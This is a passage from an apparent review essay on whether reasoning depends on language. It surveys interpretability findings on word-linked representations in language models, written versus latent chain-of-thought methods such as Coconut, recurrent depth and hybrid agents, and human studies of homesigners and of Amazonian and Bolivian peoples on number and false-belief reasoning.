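|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs on the animal that spins webs | spider | ant | 8, then 6 |
| Antonym of 小, asked in Chinese | big, bigger | long, longer | 大 ("big"), then 长 ("long") |
| Rhyme for a line ending in "night" | fight | light | "coming fight", then "morning light" |
| Famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish | French | García Márquez, then Victor Hugo |

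In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate word produced the matching new answer on 70 per cent of 50 questions with one unstated step, like the one about the spider. After the swap in the Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but still wrote fluent Spanish when told to continue the passage. It must therefore represent the language of a text in more than one form, which fits the finding that language identity is present in every layer.

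The J-space is the researchers' name for the part of the hidden states that a few of these word directions can account for. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares it to the way some people think in words. The J-lens looks only for directions linked to words, so it could hardly have found anything else. Gurnee and colleagues address this limitation well. They built a representation of each unstated step without the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that hint at the same thing in different ways. They then split it into a part made of word directions, which carried only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, and the remainder. Over 90 questions, exchanging the word-direction part changed the answer as intended 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they held the relevant word directions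 fixed, the remainder's figure fell to 6 per cent, so most of the remainder's effect on the answer passed through the directions linked to words.

They also removed the ten most active word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. With the heaviest version of this ablation, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still judge whether sentences were grammatical, recognise their sentiment and answer multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less if the model wrote out its steps. Anthropic wrote in its summary that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which is too broad given these results. But the ablation suggests that silent multi-step inference depends on the J-space while much grammatical processing does not.

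This is the best evidence so far that inference in a model operates on something tied to words, though how closely is less clear. Planning a rhyme requires a particular English word, because "fight" rhymes with "night" and the Chinese translation of "fight" does not. But counting a spider's legs could use any representation of the animal, and the lens would label it "spider" whatever form it took. After the model read the single word "shark", its J-space contents included "whale", "fish" and "ocean", so a group of word directions may together represent a broader idea. Swapping number words such as "three" at normal strength failed to redirect answers, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in another way.

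The contents can also span several tokens. "Photosynthesis" takes several tokens, and the J-lens finds only the fragment "phot". The researchers built a second lens for whole words and used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven and change the composer's nationality from Russian to German.

More importantly for the medium claim, nobody has found grammar in the J-space. A readout is a list, and Gurnee and colleagues say it doesn't show how the items are bound together. In the boiler problem, a list containing "pump", "warm" and "not" wouldn't show whether the pump or the pipe is not warm, or which depends on the other. The model must represent those relations somewhere, perhaps in a structure that the lens can't detect. Until someone finds that structure, the J-space supports only the weaker claim that inference uses representations tied to words.

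Gurnee and colleagues suggest that words have this role because a language model can act only by producing tokens, so a format close to its vocabulary needs little translation. They predict that models able to generate images could develop a visual component too. If they are right, the format reflects the kind of output a model produces, not what reasoning in general requires. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see several close similarities between the J-space and the workspace that their theory attributes to the human brain. Gurnee and colleagues stress that people's conscious contents, unlike the J-space's, include images as well as words.

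### Independence from one language and from all language

Studies of "language-agnostic" representations often merge two questions. One is whether a representation is independent of any particular language, so that it works equally well for Spanish and Polish. The other is whether the model could have acquired it without learning from language at all. EuroLLM's representation of a mill seems fairly independent of any particular language, since a patch made from Spanish and Polish prompts works in French. But EuroLLM learned about mills from text, so the experiment provides no evidence on the second question. Chen's shared neurons provide none either. They are important in six languages, which may show that they aren't specific to any one of the six, but every text the researchers used was in some language.

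Even a representation that looks nothing like language can come from text. In the 17-model audit, Wu and colleagues gave the models the names of 45 cities and trained simple probes to read latitude and longitude from the hidden states. In every model, the probes accounted for between 43 and 68 per cent of the variation in the coordinates of cities they had not seen. The layout of the world is spatial, and it is the same whether one says "Londres" or "London". The models nevertheless picked it up from written descriptions. (The models may not use this information as a map.)

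The opposite combination is also possible. Someone who grew up beside a mill might have learned what it does by watching it, but now find it easiest to use the English word when reasoning about it. Her concept would be tied to a language in its format but not in its origin.

The semantic hub results for images do not answer the second question, even though pictures are not text. Developers usually teach a language model to accept images by training it on pictures paired with captions or other text. That training may be why a model represents a picture of a mill similarly to the word "mill", so the similarity does not show that a model would have organised pictures in the same way without words. Testing that would require changing the training data.

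## Reasoning in written steps and in hidden states

Claude can work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence, but a long enough calculation won't fit into the layers of any model. Writing out the steps gets around this limit, so chain of thought is the clearest case of the working-notes claim in machines. The steps might help because their words are meaningful, or only because writing them gives the model more chance to compute. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by training models on irrelevant steps and by replacing written steps with hidden states. Both substitutes can help, but relevant written steps usually work better in mathematics.

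### Why writing adds sequential steps

As Vegesna and Dahal (2026) note in *Computational depth is all you need*, leading models have around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had six years earlier. Each layer performs many operations in parallel, but an operation that needs the result of another must happen in a later layer. One pass through the model therefore allows about 100 sequential steps, however difficult the problem is.

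A longer prompt doesn't raise this limit. When a model processes a new token, attention at layer 51 can read what layer 50 computed at every earlier position, but attention at layer 10 can't. Results move forwards through the text and upwards through the layers. In an ordinary model, the only way back to the first layer is through the token that the model writes, because that token becomes part of the input to the next pass. If a model has L layers and writes T tokens before its answer, the longest possible sequence of dependent steps grows from L to

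L × (T + 1).

A model with 100 layers that writes 50 tokens before its answer can take at most 5,100 steps in sequence, compared with 100 if it answers immediately. The useful number is lower because a token such as "the" rarely carries a result that the next step needs.

### One calculation done both ways

Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, describe written and latent reasoning in the same terms. Given a question q, the model produces some reasoning r, and then an answer that depends on both q and r. In explicit reasoning, r is a string of tokens c₁, …, cₙ, which the model generates one at a time:

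p(r | q) = p(c₁ | q) × p(c₂ | q, c₁) × … × p(cₙ | q, c₁, …, cₙ₋₁)

In latent reasoning, r is a set of number lists z₁, …, zₘ, and the model writes only the answer.

The simplest latent method changes just one thing, which is what the model receives as its next input. Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, express the difference roughly as follows:

written step: choose a token y from softmax(W_U · h_t), then set e_{t+1} = Emb(y)

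latent step: set e_{t+1} = h_t

Here h_t is the last hidden state at position t, and e_{t+1} is the input at the next position. The unembedding matrix W_U turns h_t into token scores, softmax turns those scores into probabilities, and the table Emb turns a token into its embedding, a list of numbers.

Suppose a plumber has 3 boxes of 14 pipes and uses 5. A model that reasons in writing produces "3 × 14 =" and has to choose the next token. Its hidden state might give "42" a probability of 0.9 and "32" a probability of 0.06. It picks "42", and the next pass receives the embedding of "42", just as it would if a person had typed the number. The model then writes "42 − 5 = 37".

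A latent reasoner doesn't have to choose between "42" and "32" at this step. The hidden state, which strongly favours "42" and slightly favours "32", becomes the next input, and the next pass subtracts 5 from whatever that state represents. After one or more such steps, the model switches to text and writes "37". If the hidden state represented 42 clearly, the model has lost nothing by not writing it, but if it represented a mixture of 42 and 32, the subtraction is applied to the mixture. Writing the number would have removed the mixture by forcing the model to pick one, but would have committed it to a wrong number if it picked "32".

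### How much a token and a hidden state can carry

Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, and usually much less, because most tokens in a text are fairly predictable. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, each stored with 16 bits, takes up 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as much. This comparison makes writing look more wasteful than it is, for three reasons.

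First, the model can still use its hidden state after it writes a token. In later passes, attention lets each layer read the results of lower layers from earlier passes. The limit of 16.6 bits applies only to what returns to the first layer.

Second, a note is often useful because it reduces the computation left to do, rather than because of how much information it adds. The number 42 already follows from the question about the pipes, but once it is written down, the next pass no longer has to do the multiplication.

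Third, a model can't use all of the hidden state's nominal storage. Ouali and colleagues trained one network to compress written solutions to arithmetic problems into a code of 8 lists of 512 numbers. They trained a second network to generate such a code from the question alone, by refining random noise over 20 rounds, and then to answer from the code. With 32 lists instead of 8, a decoder could recover more of the written solutions exactly (99.4 per cent, up from 96.8), but the second network's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 47.1 to 25.4 per cent. A larger code preserves more detail, all of which the network has to generate correctly. Across 66 versions of the code, how faithfully the code stored solutions was almost unrelated to whether the codes that the network generated contained correct ones (r = −0.12).

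### Whether the steps have to make sense

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes three explanations for why a chain of thought helps: the meaning of the text, the hidden states behind it, and the additional computation. Most experiments can't separate them, because asking a model to write out its steps changes all three at once.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau and others tried to isolate the computation by replacing the intermediate text with meaningless filler, a row of dots. On some tasks, this preserved much of the benefit. The dots give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel. But they are the same for every problem, so they return no result to the first layer, and the longest sequence of dependent steps stays at L. Wang is therefore probably wrong to take the result as support for the view that models gain from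 additional sequential computation. Some tasks seem to need more parallel computation instead.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used steps that were meaningful but irrelevant. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. Any legal path from start to goal counted as correct. The intermediate steps came from A*, a standard search algorithm, which repeatedly explores the square with the lowest value of

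f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start to square n, and h(n) is the distance from there to the goal if one ignores the walls. The trace of a search lists every square that the algorithm considers or finishes with, along with these two numbers.

Three models trained on mazes without loops. The first learned from 500,000 mazes with only their solutions. The second learned to write the correct trace, a record of the search through the maze, before each solution. The third trained on shuffled traces, so each maze came with its own solution but a trace from a different maze. The table gives the percentage of new mazes that each model solved.

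| Steps in the training data | Mazes of the training type | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Traces from other mazes | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

Irrelevant traces helped about as much as correct ones. When the training mazes could contain loops, irrelevant traces helped much more than correct ones. The model trained on shuffled traces solved 89.1 per cent of new mazes of that type, compared with 56.2 per cent for the model trained on correct traces.

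Valmeekam and colleagues then continued the training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The accuracy of the model trained on correct traces for mazes with loops rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of its correct answers that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. Even before this stage, learning from correct traces had not taught the models to carry out the search reliably. In another experiment, a model trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 67.8 per cent of new mazes that needed traces of that length, but only 16.2 per cent of those that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens.

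The experiment shows that a model can benefit from steps without using what they mean, but it doesn't show how. The irrelevant trace may act like a long row of dots, giving the model thousands of positions at which to work out the path in its hidden states. Alternatively, learning to predict searches through other mazes may teach a model how the squares of a grid fit together, which would be useful in any maze. Training another model with blank filler of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

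The content of the steps may still matter if a model has learned to use it. When the researchers shuffled only some of the traces, in a smaller training set, accuracy fell at first and then recovered as the proportion of shuffled traces rose. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. This fits the idea that a model can learn either to rely on its steps or to ignore them, but does worse when it can't distinguish steps that apply from steps that don't. Mazes also make the steps easier to ignore, because a network can explore many squares in parallel. Extra positions should help much less in a long sum, where each result depends on the last.

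### Continuous thoughts and recurrent depth

Two latent methods return hidden states to earlier layers without writing a token. Shibo Hao and others introduced the first, Coconut, in 2024. Its continuous thoughts are hidden states that the model receives back as inputs, as in the latent version of the pipe problem. Training starts with complete written solutions, then replaces the first written step with latent steps, then the first two, and so on until the model writes only the answer. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, explains that the method is attractive because a hidden state that never becomes a word could represent several possible next steps at once. Hao and others compared this to breadth-first search, which follows all branches of a problem level by level.

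Recurrent depth, the second method, runs the same layers several times before the model writes a token. Running a block of k layers n times gives k × n sequential layers but stores the weights of only k. A 2025 Google paper found that such a model can come close to an ordinary model with k × n layers on many reasoning tasks (summarised in 新智元, *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光*, 2026). Also in 2025, Jonas Geiping and others built a 3.5-billion-parameter model with a looped block in the middle.

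A continuous thought takes up a position in the sequence, like a written token, and later passes can refer back to it. A loop in a model with recurrent depth instead adds depth at an existing position. Such a model can still write a chain of thought, running a deeper pass for each token it writes.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a leading commercial model of this kind. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that OpenAI used recurrent depth for part of the architecture, and that its researchers said they had limited the extent of the looping. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the longest sequence of computations in the company's most advanced models, including Astra, was less than twice as long as in GPT-4 (statement translated by IT之家 in *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议*, 2026).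 He did not give the number of layers or loops, and said that OpenAI would share more details later.

By this rough figure, looping and any other changes have together given Astra less than twice as many sequential layers per token as GPT-4. A chain of thought of 1,000 tokens can multiply sequential depth by about 1,000, so Astra still gets most of its potential sequential computation from writing.

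Astra's chains of thought are shorter than those of earlier models. According to 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, thinks this is because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and needs fewer written steps. He doubts that looping has replaced some of those steps. Of two versions of OpenAI's previous model, the weaker one, Luna, used 80 per cent more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and no one attributed that difference to loops.

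### Why fully latent models struggle with mathematics

*Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that fully latent methods often do worse than written chains on tasks that need precision, such as mathematics. In one comparison, Zou and colleagues trained two versions of the same 14-billion-parameter model, one with Coconut and the other on ordinary written solutions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the Coconut version got 61.2 per cent right and the written version 83.8 per cent.

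Zhou and colleagues tried writing out only the most informative tokens. They used an existing program to score the importance of every token in a written solution, kept the top 20 per cent within each step, and replaced each stretch between them with one latent step. The model also learned when to write. In relative terms, average accuracy was 9.6 per cent higher than with fully latent methods in GPT-2 and 5.1 per cent higher in a somewhat larger model, with reasoning of similar length. Writing out the important tokens worked better than writing out random or unimportant ones.

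Writing out steps may make reasoning more precise because it corrects small errors. A slightly distorted hidden state can still make "42" the most probable token, and the next pass then receives exactly "42". A model that reasons in hidden states passes the distortion on, and it can grow with every step.

But text also has advantages unrelated to how well words work as notes. The underlying model was trained on huge amounts of text, but never on taking its own last hidden state as input. Reinforcement learning is also easier with text, because the usual algorithms raise the probability of each token in a successful answer, and a latent step has no token. Better training might therefore close much of the gap. Ouali and colleagues' method, which writes only the answer, reaches 97 per cent of the accuracy of written chains on arithmetic, in a quarter of the time.

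### Hybrid agents

Zou and colleagues built a hybrid model that reasons partly in hidden states and writes text when it needs a tool, such as a search engine. It enters latent mode by writing a special marker. From then on, a small added network R converts each last hidden state into the next input:

e_{t+1} = R(h_t) = h_t + W₂ · σ(W₁ · h_t)

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and σ is a simple non-linear function. The added network only has to learn a correction that makes h_t more like a normal input. The model returns to text when the result is closer to the embedding of an end marker than to any other token's embedding.

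Zou and colleagues trained the hybrid on 54,000 solutions in which they had marked some of the written steps as latent, and then used reinforcement learning. At 8 billion parameters, the hybrid scored 84.6 per cent on MATH500, and the better of two text-only models with the same size and training budget scored 82.8. This difference is smaller than the uncertainty they report for the mathematics tests, which averages about 4 points. The improvement was clearer on WebWalker, a test of finding information on websites. The hybrid scored 42.5 per cent and the better text-only model 32.0. The hybrid also needed about half as many steps in total. The main benefits are therefore speed and better use of tools, and there is little sign that hidden states allow better mathematics than text.

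In a set of tests, the researchers altered the model's latent steps while it was solving problems. The table gives the resulting accuracy on MATH500, in per cent.

| Change to the latent steps | 8-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 84.6 | 88.2 |
| Embedding of the nearest token in place of each step | 82.6 | 87.2 |
| No latent mode, so that the model has to write every step | 80.4 | 78.8 |
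| Steps of each latent passage in random order | 73.2 | 76.4 |
| Added random noise, twice the size of the step | 66.4 | 70.2 |
| Latent steps from another problem | 44.8 | 48.6 |

The model uses what its latent steps contain. Swapping in steps from another problem hurt performance more than adding noise did, even though the noise changed the numbers more. Misleading content seems to hurt more than a noisy version of the right content.

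This is the opposite of what happened with the mazes, where steps from other problems did no harm. Training probably explains the difference. The maze model was never trained on relevant traces, so it didn't learn to rely on them, whereas the hybrid had learned to use its steps before the researchers swapped them.

Replacing each latent step with the nearest token's embedding lowered the score by only 1 or 2 points. The choice of token carries about as much information as a written token does, so most of the hidden state's extra capacity contributed very little. This is expected, because the researchers had trained the added network to imitate the embeddings of the tokens that the latent steps replaced. The latent steps are close to ordinary text that the model doesn't write down.

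### Latent steps that do little

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) studied Coconut and the similar method CODI in small models based on GPT-2. They also trained a control on the same schedule as Coconut, but with fixed filler tokens in place of the hidden states that Coconut feeds back. They tested the models on following links through a graph and solving arithmetic problems, first normally and then without the latent steps or filler. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent.

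| Model | Graphs | Graphs, steps removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 79.0 | not tested | 41.9 | not tested |
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Filler control | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

On graphs, Coconut did much better than the written chain, but the latent steps can't explain this, since it did just as well without them. The apparent signs of breadth-first search also showed up in the filler control, which feeds no hidden states back. On arithmetic, Coconut beat the filler control by 9.3 points, as one would expect if arithmetic needs sequential steps, which filler can't supply.

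Coconut's drop to 7.7 per cent probably exaggerates its dependence on latent steps. A model that has always answered after latent steps may fail without them partly because the format is unfamiliar. A variant of Coconut trained on a mix of the stages scored 30.8 per cent with its latent steps and 39.1 per cent without them.

Kshirsagar found even less reliance on latent steps in a 14-billion-parameter model that plays chess. After latent training and reinforcement learning, 61 per cent of its moves were legal, up from 48 per cent before the reinforcement learning. Replacing every latent step with the same fixed list, or with noise of similar size, made no measurable difference. Removing the steps made the model's play slightly worse, and only setting them to exactly zero ruined it. Kshirsagar concludes that training with latent steps had improved the model's weights, and that the model hardly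 used the steps when choosing a move. The shuffled traces in the maze experiment may have helped partly in the same way. A model that improves after training with intermediate steps therefore may not be using those steps to work out its answers.

### Notes without words

These results support the working-notes claim for models on problems with many dependent steps. An ordinary model can return a result to its first layer only by writing it out, so writing extends what it can compute. But words don't seem essential for this. Hidden states can serve the same purpose, and Valmeekam's models, which had learned no natural language, wrote coordinates and numbers from a vocabulary of 944 tokens.

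The written chains that beat latent methods at arithmetic are often mostly equations. Ouali and colleagues compared latent codes learned from solutions written in sentences with codes learned from the same solutions written as bare equations. The network using the sentence codes answered 40.9 per cent of problems correctly, and the one using the equation codes answered 48.6 per cent. Equations are symbolic but not linguistic in the sense that matters for the hypothesis, so written chains may do better at mathematics because they use exact symbols, whether or not those symbols are linguistic.

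None of this counts against the learning claim. GPT-2 learned from ordinary text before it was trained to use continuous thoughts, and Coconut's training begins with written solutions. Zou's latent steps imitate token embeddings, and Ouali's codes are compressed versions of written solutions. Such a model solving the pipe problem without writing anything resembles an adult who learned arithmetic from lessons and books and now does it silently.

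The maze models are an exception, because they learned to find paths without any exposure to language. But they learned only to solve mazes from their 500,000 solved examples, and the hypothesis is meant to explain reasoning that carries over between very different subjects. Even on kinds of maze they had not trained on, the models with traces solved anywhere from none to 95.4 per cent.

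## What learning a language adds to human reasoning

To test whether learning a language adds to reasoning, researchers study people whose language lacks certain words, people who learned their first language late, and people who never learned one. Studying adults who lost their language late in life, like S.A. and G.S., can't settle this because they had already learned one. The best evidence concerns exact numbers and other people's beliefs. People who lack the relevant language often struggle with these even when the test uses no words, but it is hard to tell whether they lack a concept or only a way to keep track.

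### Vocabulary as an inheritance

Lupyan and his co-authors argue that a vocabulary contains abstractions that earlier generations worked out. Very few people could invent number words by themselves, but children readily learn them along with the rest of a language. The single word "seven" refers to what seven pipes, seven knocks and seven days have in common, and a child who knows it can combine it with other words in ways that nobody taught her. On this view, learning the word leads her to form the category, which she can then use in reasoning even when she is silent. The argument is convincing for "seven" but much weaker for "wet", because anyone can learn that category by touching water, without knowing the word.

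Some of the supporting experiments vary only the words. Lupyan and his co-authors report that people learn a category more easily if it has a name, and also if its parts are easy to name. But adults in such experiments may use the names as reminders while they sort the examples, in which case the results would support the working-notes claim equally well.

Research on relations is more relevant to the learning claim. Fedorenko and colleagues describe studies, many associated with the psychologist Dedre Gentner, in which labels helped children reason about relations such as relative size. Calling the bigger of two objects "daddy" and the smaller "baby" drew children's attention to the objects' sizes, and the children could then solve problems they had otherwise failed. Teaching non-human primates a symbol for "same" had a similar effect, so learning a symbol can help an animal notice a relation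 even without language in the full sense.

### Four adults without number words

In *Number without a language model*, Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011) tested four deaf adults aged 20 to 29 in Nicaragua. They could not hear Spanish and had no access to a sign language, so they communicated by homesign, a system of gestures that a deaf person develops at home. They had jobs, earned money and had hearing friends, but none had attended school regularly.

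The researchers chose two comparison groups to rule out other explanations. Four hearing Nicaraguans spoke fluent Spanish but, like the homesigners, had not gone to school. Two deaf Americans had used American Sign Language (ASL) for many years. The experimenter, who knew no sign language, explained the tasks to the Americans with the same gestures she used with the homesigners. If the homesigners failed because of poor instructions, the Americans should have failed too.

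In six matching tasks, participants had to reproduce a number of poker chips or knocks on the fist. The homesigners were right 93 per cent of the time for one, two or three items. The table gives the percentage of exact answers for larger sets, and the results of a task in which participants reported how many items they had seen on a card.

| Task, with more than three items | Homesigners | Unschooled hearing adults | Deaf signers |
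|---|---|---|---|
| Matching chips or knocks | 33 | 91 | 94 |
| Reporting the number on a card seen for 1 to 2 seconds | 31 | 34 | 50 |

The second row shows where the hearing adults' advantage came from. When they had no time to count, they did about as badly as the homesigners. (One of the two signers was an unusually good estimator.)

Without counting, people have to estimate. In a common model, an estimate of n objects is the true number plus a random error with a standard deviation of w × n, where w is about 0.2 for many adults. The standard deviation is then 1 for a set of 5 and 3 for a set of 15, and someone who estimates 15 objects will say exactly 15 only about one time in eight. The homesigners' answers broadly fit this model, in that they centred on the right number but often missed it. For example, one homesigner retelling a story about ten sheep held up nine fingers.

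The homesigners nevertheless understood that a set has an exact number. In another task, the experimenter put objects in a box and held up the matching number of fingers. She then stirred the objects, removed one, or doubled them, among other changes. When the number stayed the same, the homesigners gave the original gesture 97 per cent of the time. When it changed, they never gave the original gesture, and 92.5 per cent of their new gestures changed in the correct direction, whether or not they showed the exact number. They also identified banknotes correctly, and three of the four did better than chance on every money task, such as judging whether nine 10-unit coins are worth more than a 100-unit note.

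The homesigners lacked a reliable general method. They sometimes matched their fingers to visible objects one by one, which improved their accuracy, but none of them used fingers to keep track of knocks. Two of them did no better when the experimenter tapped their toes, leaving their hands free. Spaepen and colleagues suggest that homesigners may lack a stable symbol for each number, or the principle that every number n has a successor, n + 1. A list of counting words provides the symbols, and it also provides the principle to anyone who understands how the list works.

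The experiment was very small, but the difference was large and the controls were good. It shows that living among people who count and use money is not enough to give someone a general method for exact numbers. It doesn't show that number words were what was missing, because the hearing adults had also learned everything else that comes with Spanish.

### Languages with few number words

Studies of people who speak a full language with few number words help to separate these possibilities. The Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon have three words for quantity, meaning roughly "one", "two" and "many". Early tests suggested that they could not match sets of more than three objects exactly. Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, repeated the tests and found that Pirahã speakers matched large sets perfectly when they could see the objects, but made mistakes when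 they had to remember them. The researchers conclude that number words are a tool for keeping track of quantities and do not change people's underlying representation of number. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, which compares three studies of the Pirahã, gives language a more fundamental role in recognising exact quantities above three.

Comparing the Pirahã with city dwellers is difficult because the two groups differ in much besides vocabulary. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, avoided this problem by studying 30 adults from one people, the Tsimane' of Bolivia, who vary in how high they can count. They estimated the set size at which each person switched from exact matching to approximation, and found that it fell within the range that person could count aloud.

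People who can count higher may also have had more practice with numbers, which could improve their matching without help from words. But general practice would not obviously explain why people stopped matching exactly by the last number they knew. The limit also depended on the task. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tsimane' adults who could count only to about 20 did fairly well on simple matching but approximated when the tasks became harder.

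Da Silva Sinha and colleagues tested 12 speakers of Awetý, a Brazilian language with exactly twenty number words. The expression for ten means that our hands are complete, and the one for twenty means that our feet are. The speakers had little formal teaching in mathematics, but their accuracy was about 95 to 97 per cent when matching visible sets of up to 20 blocks and 88 to 92 per cent when matching recorded knocks. They did not differ reliably from 12 Portuguese speakers with more schooling, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference. People therefore don't need a standard school education to match quantities exactly up to 20. The researchers didn't test the Awetý speakers on larger sets, so the study can't show whether they can match quantities exactly beyond the range of their number words.

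People can also solve such problems without relying on words. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* describes research with Australian children who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, languages without words for high exact numbers. These children did as well on exact number tasks as English-speaking children from Melbourne. They did so by using the spatial arrangement of the objects, a strategy the Melbourne children rarely used.

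Number is therefore a less straightforward example of the learning claim than Lupyan and his co-authors imply. It supports the claim in that people have to learn the counting words and the principle behind them, and almost nobody works these out alone. But the adults who succeeded in Nicaragua were counting as they worked, and the Pirahã had trouble mainly when they had to remember a set, so the words partly serve to help people keep track of quantities during a task. Other symbols might serve the same purpose. Emma Young, writing for the British Psychological Society, gives the example of an abacus and quotes Pitt and colleagues' conclusion that people's exact numbers extend "only as far as their mastery of those symbols".

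### Language and other people's beliefs

Adult homesigners in Nicaragua have difficulty with false beliefs, which a lack of number words can't explain. In a false-belief test, someone has to predict what a mistaken person will do, such as where she will look for a toy that was moved while she was away. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, gave homesigners a version with no story to follow. They only had to circle a picture of the item that another person would choose, and they still struggled. They engaged readily with other people and showed no signs of autism, so a lack of social contact probably doesn't explain the difficulty. They had spent years watching people act on their beliefs, but people had rarely explained those beliefs to them.

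Nicaraguan Sign Language provides a second comparison. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes how deaf children at a newly expanded school turned their separate homesigns into a structured language within two cohorts. Children who joined before about age ten made the innovations. Adults who had learned only the early form of the language as children did worse on false-belief tests. They had belonged to a deaf community formed around a school, so neither isolation nor a complete lack of schooling easily explains their difficulty.

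Lupyan and his co-authors contrast such results with aphasia, where adults usually keep their understanding of other minds. We would expect this pattern if people need language to develop that understanding but not to use it afterwards.

Language might still be only the channel through which children learn about minds, a possibility Carruthers raised. Or it might also give them an abstraction. The sentence "She thinks the toy is in the box" can be true even if the toy is not in the box, so a child who masters such sentences has a model for representing a belief separately from the facts. Only this second possibility is the full learning claim.

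Some evidence supports the second. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that deaf children with delayed language were also late to understand false beliefs, even in tests that needed very few words. Both their vocabulary and their comprehension of sentences like the one about the toy predicted their scores. We can't tell from a correlation which came first, but Fedorenko and colleagues mention researchers who argue that training children on these sentences can help them pass false-belief tests.

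Two reviews from 2025 show that the age at which a child is first exposed to a language is a crude measure of what the child gets from it. *Theory of Mind Development in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals* finds that deaf children who learn to sign early from deaf caregivers do well, in some studies as well as hearing children. In hearing families, signing was not enough by itself. Caregivers also had to understand their child's needs, and many were only moderately skilled at signing. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study of deaf young adults whose scores on advanced tests were not predicted by the age at which they learned to sign. However, the study had few native signers, and its written format may have penalised people who read less well.

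### When a first language comes late

Most deaf children have hearing parents who do not sign, so many have little access to any language in their first years. Quam, Carrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities*, studied 153 children aged 3 to 7. Of these, 57 were hearing, and 27 were deaf and had learned ASL from birth. The other 69 were deaf or hard of hearing and gained access to language later, either to English through hearing aids or implants (at 2 years on average) or to ASL at school (at 3½).

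The children watched an experimenter drop small balls into a wooden elephant's head. Some or all of the balls rolled out of the trunk, and the children had to decide whether one was still stuck. The analysis covered one trial in which two balls went in and two came out, and another in which three went in and two came out. Quam and colleagues expected late access to language to make no difference, because infants, monkeys and even fish can keep track of so few objects.

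The odds of getting both trials right were about 2.6 times as high for children with language from birth as for children without it, after adjusting for age, family background and whether the child spoke or signed. Results were similar for spoken and signed languages, so deafness itself is unlikely to be the cause of the difference. Understanding how counting works also predicted success, but the advantage of early language remained after adjusting for this.

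The result doesn't necessarily support the learning claim, because an ability that infants and fish have can't depend on learning an abstraction from words. Late access might impair memory or attention, and Quam and colleagues cite evidence that late access is associated with worse non-verbal working memory. The children also had to understand instructions and reply in a language some were still learning, although the researchers excluded those who didn't understand the task. Families of children with late access had lower social status on average, and a statistical adjustment may not fully account for this.

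The same problem affects broader findings about reasoning. Quam and colleagues cite studies in which deaf children with early sign language did better at analogies, and in which those with late access did worse at finding similarities between pictures. Lupyan and his co-authors cite Gentner and others, who found that deaf children without a conventional sign language had trouble with spatial reasoning. This may be because they lacked words for spatial relations, or because they lacked conversation in general. The difficulty doesn't extend to all spatial thinking, since Spaepen's homesigners could mentally rotate shapes as well as their hearing siblings and friends.

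### Reasoning before and without language

*Newborn infants perceive abstract numbers* (2009) reports that newborns associated sets of 4 to 18 objects with sequences of sounds by number. They therefore have some idea of quantity across sight and sound before they know any words. This is evidence against the view that learning a language creates the ability to reason, which predicts that infants and animals should show very little of it. The newborns' idea of quantity is approximate, so the finding doesn't conflict with the evidence that people need symbols to handle large numbers exactly.

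Evidence about logic is more disputed. A disjunctive inference goes from "A or B" and "not A" to "B", as when a viewer who knows that either the snake or the ball is in the cup sees the snake elsewhere and concludes that the ball is in the cup. In one study cited by Kean and colleagues, researchers argue that infants can do this before they speak. Other researchers have found that children still fail simple versions at two and a half, and more complex ones even later. Kean and colleagues suggest that children may need a certain level of language first, or that they may understand the logic but lack the memory and self-control the tasks require.

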